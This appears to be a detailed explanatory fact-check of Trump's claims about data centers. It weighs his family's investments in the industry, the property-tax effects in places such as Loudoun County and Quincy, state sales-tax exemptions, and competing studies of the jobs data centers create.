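On the day of the post, the consumer group Public Citizen offered a much harsher explanation. In its statement, *Data Centers*, co-president Robert Weissman said that "Trump's family is invested in data centers" and that his "Big Tech allies" were "greasing the administration" so that it would subsidize construction. Weissman called the whole thing "a big grift for Trump", but he named no investments, gave no amounts and cited no documents.

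A month later, CREW calculated from Trump's annual financial disclosure that at the end of 2025 he owned between $2.9 million and $9.5 million in eleven companies that own, operate or equip data centers. They include Equinix and Digital Realty, which lease out data center space, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. The ranges are wide because filers report value bands, not exact sums. A year earlier, his stakes in the same companies were worth between $86,000 and $415,000. His brokers had made 292 trades in their shares since he returned to office. CREW left out his holdings in giants such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would add tens of millions of dollars.

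Stockton and Slade used a broader category and arrived at "up to $25 million" at the end of 2025. That figure is the top of the possible range, and their list includes firms such as Texas Instruments and Linde, which have many customers outside the data center business.

The shares look like a weak motive for opposing most of the electorate, because these sums are small for Trump. Forbes estimated his wealth at $7.3 billion in September 2025, according to The Daily Beast, so even $25 million would be about a third of one percent of it. The shares do give him a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, although federal conflict-of-interest laws generally don't apply to a president.

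Trump says outside brokers make the trades. In May, a Trump Organization spokesperson said that neither Trump nor his family "plays any role in selecting, directing, or approving specific investments", and White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said, "There are no conflicts of interest," according to Axios' *Trumpworld's presidential gold rush* (2026). Both were responding to questions about his trading in general, more than three months before Weissman's accusation.

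Trump's son Eric went further and wrote that the family's assets were in a blind trust that invested in broad market indexes (Fortune, 2026). In a blind trust, an independent manager makes the investment decisions and the owner doesn't know what the trust holds. But *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a September report in The Washington Post that the president, unlike his recent predecessors, had not put his assets in a blind trust. His disclosures also name the companies, so he can find out what he owns even if he doesn't choose the investments himself.

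One filing released in May listed 3,642 trades in the first three months of 2026. A manager who copies an index by buying each company separately could produce a list that long. However, *How Trump's 'unusual' brokerage account traded around his own market-moving decisions* (Roytburg, 2026) described the account as selling hyperscalers and buying energy stocks during the Iran war. That sounds more like active trading than index investing, as Eric Trump's critics would expect. But a president trying to profit from the largest data center companies would be unlikely to sell hyperscalers.

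The family's most direct venture in the field was brief. In February 2025, Eric and Donald Trump Jr. helped launch American Data Centers, which was to focus on AI infrastructure, with the investment firm Dominari Holdings, Data Center Dynamics reported. Within about six weeks, Hut 8, a bitcoin mining and AI company, took an 80% stake. Hut 8 renamed the company American Bitcoin and limited it to bitcoin, according to Bisnow's *Bitcoin Data Center Firm Backed By Trump's Sons May Go Public*. Hut 8 kept AI chip hosting for itself, Fortune (2025) reported.

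The brothers still have indirect stakes. They own about 12% of Dominari, whose investment arm has raised more than $1 billion for companies in AI, data centers, drones and other fields, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Webull. Their spokespeople called them "passive" backers who have no dealings with federal agencies on behalf of those companies. Donald Trump Jr. is also a partner at 1789 Capital, which invests in AI companies. Axios reported in May that the firm's assets had grown from $200 million to $3.5 billion in a year. Truthout reports that another family venture hopes to build a nuclear fusion plant to power AI.

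Weissman was therefore right that the family had money in the industry, but he offered no evidence that the money explains the president's position. Technology leaders have spent heavily in support of the administration, as a Bloomberg columnist quoted in Semafor's *Communities opposed to data centers will end up "backwards and poor"* (2026) noted. They could have been buying influence or rewarding a politician who already agreed with them. The timing of Trump's own investments doesn't settle the matter either, because his data center holdings grew during 2025, the year he signed the permitting order, and CREW's year-end totals don't show whether most of the buying came before or after the order.

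## Do communities with data centers get far lower taxes?

Some do. Loudoun County, Virginia, and the town of Quincy, Washington, have cut their property tax rates deeply, largely because of data centers. Few other places have matched them. Many projects are small relative to the local budget, and many local governments waive most of the tax to attract a project. Most states also exempt data center equipment from sales tax, so part of what a county gains comes out of the state budget.

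Property tax is the fairest test of Trump's promise because local governments depend heavily on it and a data center full of servers is worth far more than most other things that could be built on the same land.

### How one large taxpayer can lower everyone's bill

Local officials usually decide how much money to raise from property tax (the levy) and divide it by the tax base, which is the total taxable value of land, buildings and, in some states, equipment. The result is roughly the tax rate. If a large new taxpayer adds to the tax base and the levy stays the same, everyone's rate falls.

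In a hypothetical county with a property tax levy of $50 million and a tax base of $5 billion, the rate is 1%, and the owner of a $300,000 house pays $3,000. If a data center adds $2 billion of taxable value and the levy stays the same, the rate drops to about 0.71% and the homeowner pays about $2,143. But if the county grants the data center a 75% abatement, only $500 million of its value is taxed, and the homeowner pays about $2,727.

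Servers also lose value quickly. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that some computing equipment lasts as little as three years when used for AI. If $1.5 billion of the new value was equipment, and it lost 80% of its value without the owner replacing it, the tax base would shrink to $5.8 billion and the homeowner's bill would rise back to $2,586, even with no abatement. Buying new servers would keep the base up, so the county's finances come to depend on when the company upgrades.

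| Made-up county | Levy | Taxable base | Tax on a $300,000 house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $50 million | $5 billion | $3,000 |
| Data center fully taxed | $50 million | $7 billion | $2,143 |
| Data center with a 75% abatement | $50 million | $5.5 billion | $2,727 |
| Fully taxed, equipment down 80% | $50 million | $5.8 billion | $2,586 |
| 75% abatement, equipment down 80% | $50 million | $5.2 billion | $2,885 |
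| Fully taxed, levy up $10 million | $60 million | $7 billion | $2,571 |

The $10 million levy increase in the last row could happen for two reasons. Many states give less school aid to places with more taxable property, on the theory that they can pay more themselves. If the state cut the county's aid by $10 million, the county would have to raise its levy by that much to keep the same schools. Or officials might choose to spend another $10 million on roads and salaries. The homeowner pays $2,571 either way, but gets something extra only in the second case. A levy of $70 million would bring the bill back to $3,000, leaving the homeowner with no tax cut.

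Virginia's aid formula counts real estate, residents' income and retail sales as local wealth, but not servers. This helps a county like Loudoun keep more of the tax revenue from data centers.

### Loudoun County

Loudoun County, just outside Washington, DC, has the country's largest concentration of data centers. It cut its real estate tax rate every year for a decade, from $1.145 per $100 of assessed value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025, a 30% drop, according to a county statement quoted in Unleash Prosperity's *Do Data Centers Increase Your Taxes?*. Slides by Buddy Rizer, the county's economic development director, show a rate of $1.285 in fiscal year 2012. Neighboring Fairfax County charged $1.155 in fiscal 2026, according to Rizer's *Loudoun's Evolution* (2026).

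*Workloads Watts Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025) reports that data centers provided 38% of Loudoun County's general fund revenue while occupying less than 3% of its land. Most of that money comes from taxes on the servers. Loudoun taxes computer equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, more than five times its rate on real estate, so $1 billion of equipment brings in $41.5 million a year, while a building of the same value brings in about $8 million. In fiscal 2020 the county collected roughly $330 million from data centers' computer equipment and $70.4 million from their real estate, according to county staff figures quoted by NetChoice, a technology trade association.

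The county also says it collects $26 in tax for every $1 of services it provides to data centers, a figure quoted in Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*. The ratio is plausible because data centers add few students to schools, which are the biggest expense for most counties. It leaves out harms that don't show up in the county budget, such as noise.

A homeowner's savings are harder to estimate. Rizer has put them at about $3,800 a year for the average homeowner, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County’s commercial tax base initiative*. The median home sold in Loudoun in February 2026 cost $760,000. For the owner of that house to save $3,800, the tax rate without data centers would have to be about $1.30, which is close to the actual rate in 2012. So the estimate seems to attribute the entire fall in the rate since then to data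 centers. But house prices also rose over those years, which would let the county raise the same money at a lower rate even without data centers.

The county itself makes a more modest claim, that the rate would likely be "more than $1" without the industry. On the same $760,000 house, a rate of $0.805 instead of $1 saves about $1,480 a year. That is a lot of money, and the saving would be larger if the rate were above $1.

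A lower rate doesn't always mean a lower bill, though. The owner of a house whose assessed value rose by 42% between 2016 and 2025 would owe the same tax at the new rate as at the old one, and house prices across the country rose by more than that. Loudoun kept the rate at $0.805 in its latest budget, but officials expected the average homeowner's bill to rise by about $141 because of higher values, Blue Ridge Leader reported. The board cut the tax on vehicles to offset the increase. Many Loudoun homeowners have probably avoided a large increase rather than seen their bills fall.

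Loudoun has also spent a good part of the money. According to Rizer's 2026 slides, commercial taxes have covered the "expansion of county government", including new schools. The Loudoun Coalition, a residents' group that works from county budget data, found in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) that spending by county departments grew an average of 10% a year from fiscal 2023 to 2027. Rizer's population figures imply growth of less than 2% a year between 2020 and 2025. The group also found that data centers now pay 45% of all local taxes and account for 69% of the latest increase. It expects the construction boom to end, so it wants the county to slow spending growth and use "excess" data center taxes to avoid new debt.

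Loudoun has already had that problem on a small scale. One year it overestimated its revenue because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly because of power grid problems. Officials then considered putting more than $70 million into a stabilization fund, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. The county created the fund in 2023, and its proposed fiscal 2026 budget added another $47.7 million, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*.

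### Quincy

Data centers changed finances even more in Quincy, a farming town of about 8,500 people in central Washington. The city's property tax rate fell from $3.12 per $1,000 of value in 2006, before the data centers arrived, to $1.97 in 2016 and $0.88 in 2025, according to the Washington Department of Revenue's *Data Center Workgroup* (2025), a report by a state panel that included officials, utilities, unions, environmental groups and the industry. The city's tax on a $300,000 house would be $263 at the 2025 rate, compared with $936 at the 2006 rate.

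The 70% cut applies only to the city's part of the bill, though people often describe it as a cut in Quincy's property taxes as a whole. Homeowners there also pay levies for schools, the county, the state and other services. The panel's figures for Grant County, which includes Quincy, allow a rough estimate of the change in the whole bill. In 2006 the county's ten largest taxpayers owned property assessed at $313 million and paid $4.2 million, or about $13.60 per $1,000. By 2025 the ten largest, seven of them data centers, owned $6.1 billion and paid $54.3 million, or about $8.80 per $1,000, a fall of about 35%. The properties aren't the same in both years and not all of them are in Quincy, so the fall for a Quincy homeowner could be larger or smaller, but it is unlikely to be close to 70%.

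Even 35% is a large cut, and the town improved its services at the same time. Quincy has a new city hall, fire station, high school and hospital. Sidewalks used to line about 5% of its streets and now line about 80%. (Voters had to approve some of the borrowing, including a bond for the high school.)

Data centers pay more than half of Quincy's property taxes, though the exact share is uncertain. *What the Data Center Boom Means for Washington Local Governments*, by MRSC, a nonprofit that advises those governments, gives a reported figure of about 75%. *Can Trump Save Public Perception of Data Centers?* (Mitchell, 2026) attributes a figure of 57% to Taylor Budowich, a former Trump aide who now leads a group promoting the industry.

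Washington law helped. The state has no property-tax break for data centers, so Quincy could tax them in full. It also limits how fast a local government's regular levy can grow, apart from an allowance for new construction, so some of the gain goes toward lower rates. East Wenatchee, another town with a cluster of data centers, shows a similar pattern. The tax rate on the one parcel the panel checked there fell from $9.82 per $1,000 in 2023 to $7.82 in 2025.

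### Why most places gain less

Grieve found in *Trump Says AI Data Centers Make Towns 'Rich'* that Loudoun and Quincy come up constantly because there are few other cases of residents receiving major property-tax relief. Quincy is tiny but has about 30 data centers, and Loudoun, which is large, has many more. A town that approves one data center shouldn't expect the same tax relief.

Rosemount, Minnesota, is probably a closer guide to what such a town would get. In September 2026, Meta was about to open the state's first hyperscale data center there. *Big Tech wants to build a data center in your city* (Martucci, 2026) reports the city's estimate that Meta could pay it up to $20 million in property taxes over 20 years. That averages up to $1 million a year, which could replace about 1.5% of the $68.8 million the city took in during 2024. Minneapolis expects smaller data centers in old downtown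 buildings, and its staff told the city council that the net benefit to the budget was hard to determine.

Large receipts don't guarantee a large tax cut either. Prince William County, south of Loudoun, collected $293.7 million from data centers in tax year 2024, up 77% from the year before, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). Its fiscal 2027 budget lowered the real estate rate from $0.906 to $0.865 per $100, and the average homeowner's bill fell by $56, according to the county's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget*.

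Some counties have cut taxes before a data center opens. Effingham County, Georgia, is due to get a $20 billion OpenAI data center, and in the week of Trump's post its commissioners approved their part of a plan to cut the average household's property tax by an estimated 40%. OpenAI would get a 50% abatement for 15 years and still be the county's largest taxpayer. Construction isn't expected to start until 2028, so the first cuts rely on money from selling the land, which the county can spend only once. If the project is late or shrinks, commissioners will have to find another source or raise the rate again.

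Places differ most in how much tax they waive. Oregon has no sales tax to exempt companies from, so its main incentive is a property tax break. In Morrow County, tax-exempt data center property was worth $7.3 billion in 2025, while all taxed property was worth $4.2 billion. The companies paid $23.9 million in place of $123.6 million in exempted tax, according to the Oregon State Assessors and Tax Collectors Association's *Administration of Data Center Valuation and Property Tax Incentives* (2026). In neighboring Umatilla County, they paid $14.2 million in place of $119.7 million. These discounts, about 81% and 88%, are larger than the 75% in the made-up example.

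The money also doesn't reach everyone who provides services. A city or port that sponsors an Oregon enterprise zone keeps the fees it negotiates, and the county may get none of them. Payments under another program go to local taxing districts other than schools. Exemptions can last up to 15 years, and the assessors say that when one ends, companies often go to court to argue that their property is worth less. The assessors also say the incentives bring "little or no financial return to taxing districts" while they last.

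Mark Morgan, the assistant city manager of Hermiston, in Umatilla County, disagrees. He told Grieve that Amazon chose Hermiston for its tax exemption, so "we can't give away something we never had in the first place". Amazon paid more in taxes and fees last year than the city's next 12 largest property taxpayers combined paid in taxes. Hermiston has used the money to rebuild its city hall and renovate its library. It has not cut property taxes, which isn't surprising because Oregon's constitution fixes most local tax rates, so a bigger tax base mainly brings in more money.

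Morgan also thinks Hermiston could offer less today, since good sites have become scarce. Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors simpler taxes, told Grieve that communities often waived much of the property tax a decade or so ago but are much less likely to now. If they are right, a community negotiating in 2026 could do better than the Oregon counties did. It would need to be willing to turn down a bad offer, which is harder if its officials believe Trump's claim that "plenty of other places" want the project.

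### What states give up

Abatements mostly cost the locality, while sales-tax exemptions mostly cost the state. At least 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centers. The sales-tax exemptions have cost far more than states expected because AI chips are expensive and owners replace them often.

Data center operators in Virginia bought $21.7 billion of tax-exempt equipment and software in fiscal 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). They bought $33.2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The exemption cost the state $1.6 billion that year, about 16 times what officials had first projected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*. Other states also underestimated the cost of their exemptions.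 The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported on Texas's underestimate, and AutoInformed's *Data Center Tax Abatements Threaten State Budgets and You* gives the latest projection for Georgia.

| State | Early estimate or cost | Later estimate or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million a year | $1.6 billion (fiscal 2025) | Bloomberg Government |
| Texas | $130 million (for 2025) | Over $1 billion (for 2025) | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
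| Georgia | $10 million (2020) | $2.5 billion (fiscal 2026, projected) | Bloomberg Government; AutoInformed |
| Illinois | $10 million (first year) | $370 million (fourth year) | Bloomberg Government |

The Georgia projection comes from a report by Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that tracks business subsidies and wants states to end these exemptions. The group also projects that the Texas exemption will cost about $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). The group's opposition to the exemptions is a reason to treat its projections with some care, but the states' own figures show the same growth. The national total is unknown because 14 states don't disclose their losses, according to a study by the group covered in *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (States Newsroom, 2026).

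Localities share some of these losses. Georgia's exemption waives local as well as state sales taxes, which Good Jobs First says will cost local governments $1.1 billion in 2026. Perez reports in *Virginia schools losing millions from data center tax breaks* that the group estimated Virginia schools lost more than $250 million in 2025. A Georgia county that announces a property-tax gain should therefore subtract the sales tax it lost to the exemption.

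Defenders of the exemptions say they aren't subsidies. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* argues that states almost always exempt business equipment because a sales tax is supposed to fall on the final product. Walczak makes the same argument, and 41 states do exempt manufacturing equipment. But states tax many other business purchases, including ordinary office computers. Even if the exemption is good tax policy, a state that expected to lose $130 million and loses $1 billion still has to make up the difference.

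### Would the projects have come anyway?

Whether an exemption is worth its cost depends mostly on how many data centers a state would have without it. Tech Brew's *The data center pitch vs. the numbers* reports that Virginia's legislative auditors found the state got back an average of 48 cents in other taxes for each dollar it waived between 2014 and 2023. Tech Brew's conclusion that the state is losing 52 cents on the dollar assumes that Virginia would have collected every waived dollar without the exemption. Virginia would have collected no sales tax on servers that companies installed in other states instead.

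Audits in Virginia and Georgia both concluded that as much as 90% of the investment would not have happened without the incentives, according to the Washington state panel. Assume that this is right and that the 48 cents already reflects it. For every $100 the exemption waives, Virginia would have collected only $10 without it. It gives up that $10 and gains $48 in other taxes, so it comes out $38 ahead. Now assume that half of the data centers would have come anyway. Virginia gives up $50, and the other taxes it owes to the exemption shrink to about $27, so it loses $23. The break-even point is where about 35% would have come anyway. (This ignores any extra public spending that data centers require.)

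Much therefore depends on that 90%, which is an upper limit and hard to verify. The Virginia calculation also covers the years before most of the AI boom. Since then companies have struggled to find enough electricity, and industry members of the Washington panel said that without power none of the other factors matter. A state that can supply power quickly has less need to offer a tax break. Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) reported that more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their exemptions, and that opponents saw signs that much of the construction would go ahead without the tax breaks.

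Both sides could be partly right, because states compete with each other. A state that drops its exemption while 37 others keep theirs may well lose projects. If all of them dropped it, companies would still have to build their data centers somewhere. So the exemption can bring many data centers to Virginia while adding very few nationwide.

Virginia's local gains also look large compared with the state's loss. The exemption cost the state $1 billion in fiscal 2024, according to JoJack (2025), in *JLARC*. If the state recovered only 48% of that, the least favorable reading, it lost about $520 million. Prince William County's $293.7 million and the roughly $423 million that Loudoun was already collecting in fiscal 2020 total about $717 million. State and local governments together may therefore have gained more than they lost. But the gains went to a few counties, mostly in northern Virginia,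 while taxpayers across the state shared the loss.

Virginia lawmakers fought over the data center tax exemption in 2026 and ended their regular session without a budget because of it. They eventually kept the exemption, which runs until 2035 and can last until 2050 for the largest investors. They also agreed to a separate $1.2 billion charge on data centers over two years, Virginia Business reported. Ohio and Illinois paused their incentives for new projects.

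Washington State offers a more direct test of whether an exemption attracts construction. In 2022 it began exempting data centers in King, Pierce and Snohomish counties, the urban area around Seattle. Washington State JLARC's *2026 tax preference review* (2026), by the legislature's auditors, found that the exemption had saved companies an estimated $42.4 million, but that they had used it only to refurbish existing data centers, not to build new ones. The review recommended letting the exemption expire.

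Critics of data center tax breaks can fairly cite this audit, but it didn't examine the separate exemption for rural counties, which applies to Quincy, where land and power are easier to find. The urban exemption may also have done some good without leading to a new building. The owner of Centeris, a data center in Puyallup, told the state panel that the exemption was why the property went from vacant to full, and the auditors found that data centers paid more property tax after refurbishment.

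Washington's lawmakers had already decided to narrow both exemptions. A 2026 law ended them for refurbishments and replacement servers but kept them for equipment in new data centers, according to a bill report from the Washington State Legislature (2026). Replacements account for much of the money at stake. The Tax Foundation estimates that a $5 billion data center could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment, as Hong reported, and Washington's 6.5% state sales tax on $1 billion would be $65 million. Quincy could lose from the change even as the state gains. If companies respond by keeping old servers longer, the equipment will be worth less, and the town's other taxpayers will have to cover more of the levy.

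## Do data centers bring jobs all over the place?

A large data center project employs thousands of construction workers, but the finished site usually needs only a few dozen to a few hundred people. Data centers also support jobs at suppliers and local businesses, though economists disagree about how many. Even one of the more favorable studies found almost none in less populated counties.

### Construction workers and permanent staff

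Data center companies in Virginia told JLARC, the state legislature's auditors, that a building usually takes 12 to 18 months to complete, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Once open, a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). The auditors also found that the permanent jobs tend to pay well.

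Meta's new campus in Lebanon, Indiana, is far larger. The company broke ground in February 2026 and plans to spend more than $10 billion on the 1-gigawatt site. Meta (2026) expects more than 4,000 construction jobs at the peak and about 300 permanent ones. It will put up 13 buildings, ten of them data centers, on 1,500 acres in up to six phases, according to IEDC's *Gov. Braun Breaks Ground on $10B Meta Data Center Campus* (2026), a release from the state's economic development agency. The 300 permanent jobs work out to about 30 for each data center building, or one for every five acres.

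In an article about Trump's post, Gioino calculated that Lebanon would have 13 construction jobs for every one that lasts. The ratio is correct, but it compares peak construction employment with jobs that could last for decades. Suppose construction takes six years and employs 2,000 people on average. That would be 12,000 person-years of work, which the 300 permanent staff would match in 40 years. Over the life of the campus, the permanent jobs could matter about as much as the construction jobs, but no more than 300 people would hold them at any one time.

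All these figures are forecasts, and they don't show how many of the jobs would go to people who already live near Lebanon. A small county is unlikely to have thousands of available electricians and pipefitters, so many of the builders will probably commute or move there temporarily.

Forecasts for other large sites are similar. Vantage Data Centers' site outside Reno, Nevada, was to create 73 permanent jobs over a decade and more than 4,000 temporary construction jobs, according to business records cited by The Nevada Independent. Meta's site in Rosemount, Minnesota, could support 148 permanent jobs, Martucci reported. In *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*, Louisiana Economic Development promised at least 500 permanent jobs and 5,000 construction workers at the peak for a campus on which Meta then planned to spend $10 billion.

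### Jobs at suppliers and local businesses

A data center may hire a local firm to maintain its generators, and the firm's technicians may eat lunch at a nearby diner. Economists call the jobs at the maintenance firm indirect and the jobs at the diner induced. Nobody can count either kind by visiting the site, so impact studies usually estimate them with an input-output model.

The model starts with a table showing how much each industry buys from every other industry. The analyst enters what the data center spends, and the model traces the money to suppliers, to their suppliers, and to the shops where all of their workers spend their wages. It then converts the spending into jobs, using the average number of workers each industry needs per million dollars. The multiplier is the total number of jobs, including those at the data center, divided by the number at the data center. If 100 jobs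 at a data center support 200 elsewhere, the multiplier is 3, though some studies leave out the original jobs and report 2.

These models count gross jobs, meaning every job connected to the spending. A community gains only the net jobs, those that wouldn't have existed otherwise. In *Understanding the True Benefits of Both Energy Efficiency and Job Creation*, Bell argues that it is misleading to credit a coal plant with creating 100 jobs if the same money would have supported 170 in energy efficiency. Input-output models also assume that workers are available. If an electrician leaves a homebuilder to work on a data center and the homebuilder can't find a replacement, the model counts a new job even though total employment hasn't changed.

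Estimates for Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, show how much the results depend on these choices.

The lowest estimate, about 7,600 people working in Virginia's data centers in 2024, comes from *Artificial Jobs* (2026) by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that wants a national moratorium. A study for the Northern Virginia Technology Council, an industry group, counted 12,140 operational jobs in 2023 and estimated 78,140 jobs in all, according to the press release *Virginia data centers supported 78,140 jobs and $31.4 billion in economic output*. The highest estimate for the state, 49,000 direct jobs and 201,100 in total, comes from *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026) by the accounting firm PwC.

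| Estimate for Virginia | Year | Jobs at data centers | All jobs supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food & Water Watch | 2024 | 7,600 | No estimate |
| NVTC | 2023 | 12,140 | 78,140 |
| JLARC | Annual average | Not separated | 74,000 |
| PwC | 2024 | 49,000 | 201,100 |

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts as a data center job. Food & Water Watch criticized an earlier edition of PwC's report, which the industry's Data Center Coalition commissioned, for counting everyone in the government's data processing and hosting category, which includes many software and web-hosting businesses. Virginia had about a third of the country's data center capacity in 2024 but only 4% of the jobs in that category, which is hard to explain if most of those jobs were in data centers. The criticism looks right, and overcounting direct jobs also inflates the total.

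NVTC and JLARC arrived at similar totals but disagree about how many of the jobs come from construction and how many from operations. NVTC estimated that each job inside a data center supports 3.5 others in the state. On that basis, running the data centers would account for about 54,600 of the 78,140 jobs. JLARC attributed 59,000 of its 74,000 jobs to construction and only 15,000 to operations, with suppliers included in both. If JLARC is right, most of the jobs would disappear without new construction. A newer study for NVTC found a lower multiplier of "more than two additional jobs" for each operational one, according to NVTC's *Virginia data centers drive $40 billion in statewide economic impact*.

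PwC's figures suggest that construction accounted for most of the recent job growth. Between 2023 and 2024, direct jobs in Virginia rose by 2%, or about 1,100. Jobs supported by capital spending, which means spending on buildings and equipment, rose by 57%, or about 15,200.

### The Brookings study

An impact study predicts jobs from spending. Bahar and Wright (2026) instead looked at what happened to employment after data centers opened, in a study for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. *New evidence on data center employment effects* links about 1,500 data centers, and 52 projects that companies announced and then cancelled, to county figures on jobs and wages from 2003 to 2024.

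In the decade after a place got its first large data center, employment rose by 56% in data processing and by 43% in telecommunications. Both industries are small in most counties, so these increases amount to only about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. That estimate seems to cover only those two industries, so it would leave out construction workers and any new jobs in shops and restaurants. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2% to 5%.

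The cancelled projects are included because companies don't choose sites at random, which is a problem for all research of this kind. They look for cheap land, plenty of power and good fiber-optic connections, and they have tended to pick places that were already growing. An earlier paper, Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (2026), found that private employment grew by 13.6% between 2003 and 2007 in counties that would later get a large data center, compared with 7.8% in other counties. Simply comparing the two groups would mistake growth that was coming anyway for an effect of data centers.

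A place where a company announced a data center and then cancelled it makes a better comparison, because a company had already judged it suitable. It probably had the land, power and connections, and perhaps the same growing economy. If a place that got its data center gains more jobs than a place where one was cancelled, the data center is more likely to be the reason.

The comparison still depends on why the projects failed. The study would make data centers look better than they are if companies tended to cancel where the local economy was weakening, and worse if prosperous towns tended to turn them away. And because 52 is a small number to compare with 1,500, a few unusual places could shift the result.

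The estimates have already changed a lot. The earlier paper, from May, used about 770 data centers and compared each county with a weighted mix of similar counties that had none. It found that total private employment rose by 4% to 5%, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county, and that wages rose by about 3%. The revised paper no longer finds a wage gain. The 4,400 figure covers every private industry, so it's fairer to compare the new estimate with the 500 jobs that the May paper found in the information industry, which includes data processing and telecommunications. Even that is at least two and a half times the new figure. The revised result uses more data and a better comparison group, but another revision wouldn't be surprising.

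Bahar and Wright also separated hyperscale data centers from colocation centers, whose owners rent space to other companies. Both types added data processing jobs, but only places with hyperscale centers gained telecommunications jobs. They think this is because a company like Google needs fiber connections and network staff nearby, while a colocation center's tenants may have no employees in the area.

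### Does the study apply to today's sites?

The data end in 2024, so only places whose first large data center opened by about 2014 have a full decade of results. Data centers have grown much larger since then. The May paper described a typical hyperscale campus as costing $500 million to $2 billion, drawing 100 to 500 megawatts and employing 50 to 200 people. The Lebanon campus will have at least twice that capacity and cost at least five times as much, but Meta plans to employ only about 300 people there permanently.

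Staff numbers have therefore risen much more slowly than cost or power use. The study's main finding, a modest number of lasting jobs, is likely to hold for the new sites too, even if the number is somewhat higher. The study is a weaker guide to construction jobs, because thousands of workers on a six-phase campus would show up clearly in a county's annual figures, while a small building that takes a year to finish may barely affect them.

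The larger sites might also affect housing differently, because those workers need somewhere to live. A rise of 2% to 5% adds $6,000 to $15,000 to the value of a $300,000 house. That helps homeowners, but renters and first-time buyers would pay more without earning more. The result is an average over a wide area, so a house next to a data center could lose value while others in the county gain.

Other research on home prices conflicts. A June working paper found slower price growth in communities affected by data centers, according to The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026). In September the National Association of Realtors concluded that the effect varies by neighborhood. "There is no single data center effect," said its chief economist, Lawrence Yun, as quoted in Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing* (2026).

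### Studies that found more jobs, or none

Yue and Zeng (2026), two researchers at Georgia Tech, found much larger gains in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*. They tracked counties before and after their first data center opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. They found that local employment rose by about 0.9% in the first three years and by roughly 3.5% in the longer term, while wages eventually rose by 5%. Nearly all of the gains were in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by about 4.1%. In less populated counties, the effects on jobs and wages were negligible.

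Yue and Zeng's explanation is that cities already have the construction contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers that a data center uses. A rural county has to bring them in, and much of the money leaves the county with them. That seems plausible, but cities that attract data centers may also have been growing faster for other reasons. Bahar and Wright used cancelled projects to avoid this problem.

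*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve that problem with geography. Companies often laid fiber-optic cable along existing routes such as railroads, so some counties got good connections because the terrain had once made a route cheap to build. Those counties later became more attractive for data centers, for reasons that had little to do with their recent growth. The paper found lasting gains in employment, higher wages and sustained increases in house prices. The method's weak point is that good fiber connections might have attracted other employers over the same years. The researchers found that the old routes didn't predict growth before the data center boom, which helps, but this can't rule out the effect of other businesses that arrived during it.

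At the other extreme, Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* compared employment across Texas's 254 counties before and after data centers opened and found almost no net effect. The one reliable gain was about 195 jobs per data center in nonresidential building construction. Data processing jobs appeared when a data center opened, but losses elsewhere in the information industry seemed to cancel them out. Some of the "new" workers may have done much the same work before at telecommunications companies, where their jobs were counted under a different industry code.

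Hicks's result doesn't prove the effect is zero. One of the estimates for data processing was 153 jobs per data center, within the range Bahar and Wright found, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In a county with 300,000 jobs, an increase of 150 is very hard to detect.

The studies disagree most about cities. Apart from the most favorable evidence, the results from Yue and Zeng, Hicks, and Bahar and Wright all suggest that a rural county will gain few lasting jobs beyond those at the site. Many of the largest new campuses are going to such counties because land there is cheap.

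### One permanent job for every $54 million

After Trump's post, Gioino compared data centers in Virginia, which create one permanent job for every $54 million invested, with the broader economy, where $1 million invested supports 17 jobs on average. These figures imply that data centers create more than 900 times fewer jobs per dollar.

Gioino took the comparison from MinnPost's *Do data centers have low rates of permanent job creation* (2026), a fact-check published four days before the post. MinnPost had taken the two numbers from unrelated sources.

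The $54 million figure comes from Food & Water Watch. The group divided the promised investment by the promised permanent jobs inside data centers, using announcements recorded by Virginia's economic development agency from 2020 to late 2025. The same records going back to 1990 give $13 million per job. Food & Water Watch acknowledges that the records may omit some data centers and may not fully account for expansions. Its estimate for recent years is also higher than the figures for several individual projects, including about $33 million per job for Lebanon and $18.6 million for an Iowa project that MinnPost cited.

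The other number, an average of 17.3 jobs per $1 million, comes from Bell's article, which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published. It was calculated from an input-output model with 2011 data. It includes jobs at suppliers and in local shops, and defines a "job" as one year of work. The $54 million figure leaves out suppliers, shops and construction workers, and counts each job once, however long it lasts.

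Bell's figures include 20.3 jobs for every $1 million spent on construction. If a third of the $54 million went to construction and the rest to imported chips, the model would give about 365 jobs for the same investment that Food & Water Watch counts as one job. Neither number is wrong for its own purpose, but comparing them is misleading because they measure different things.

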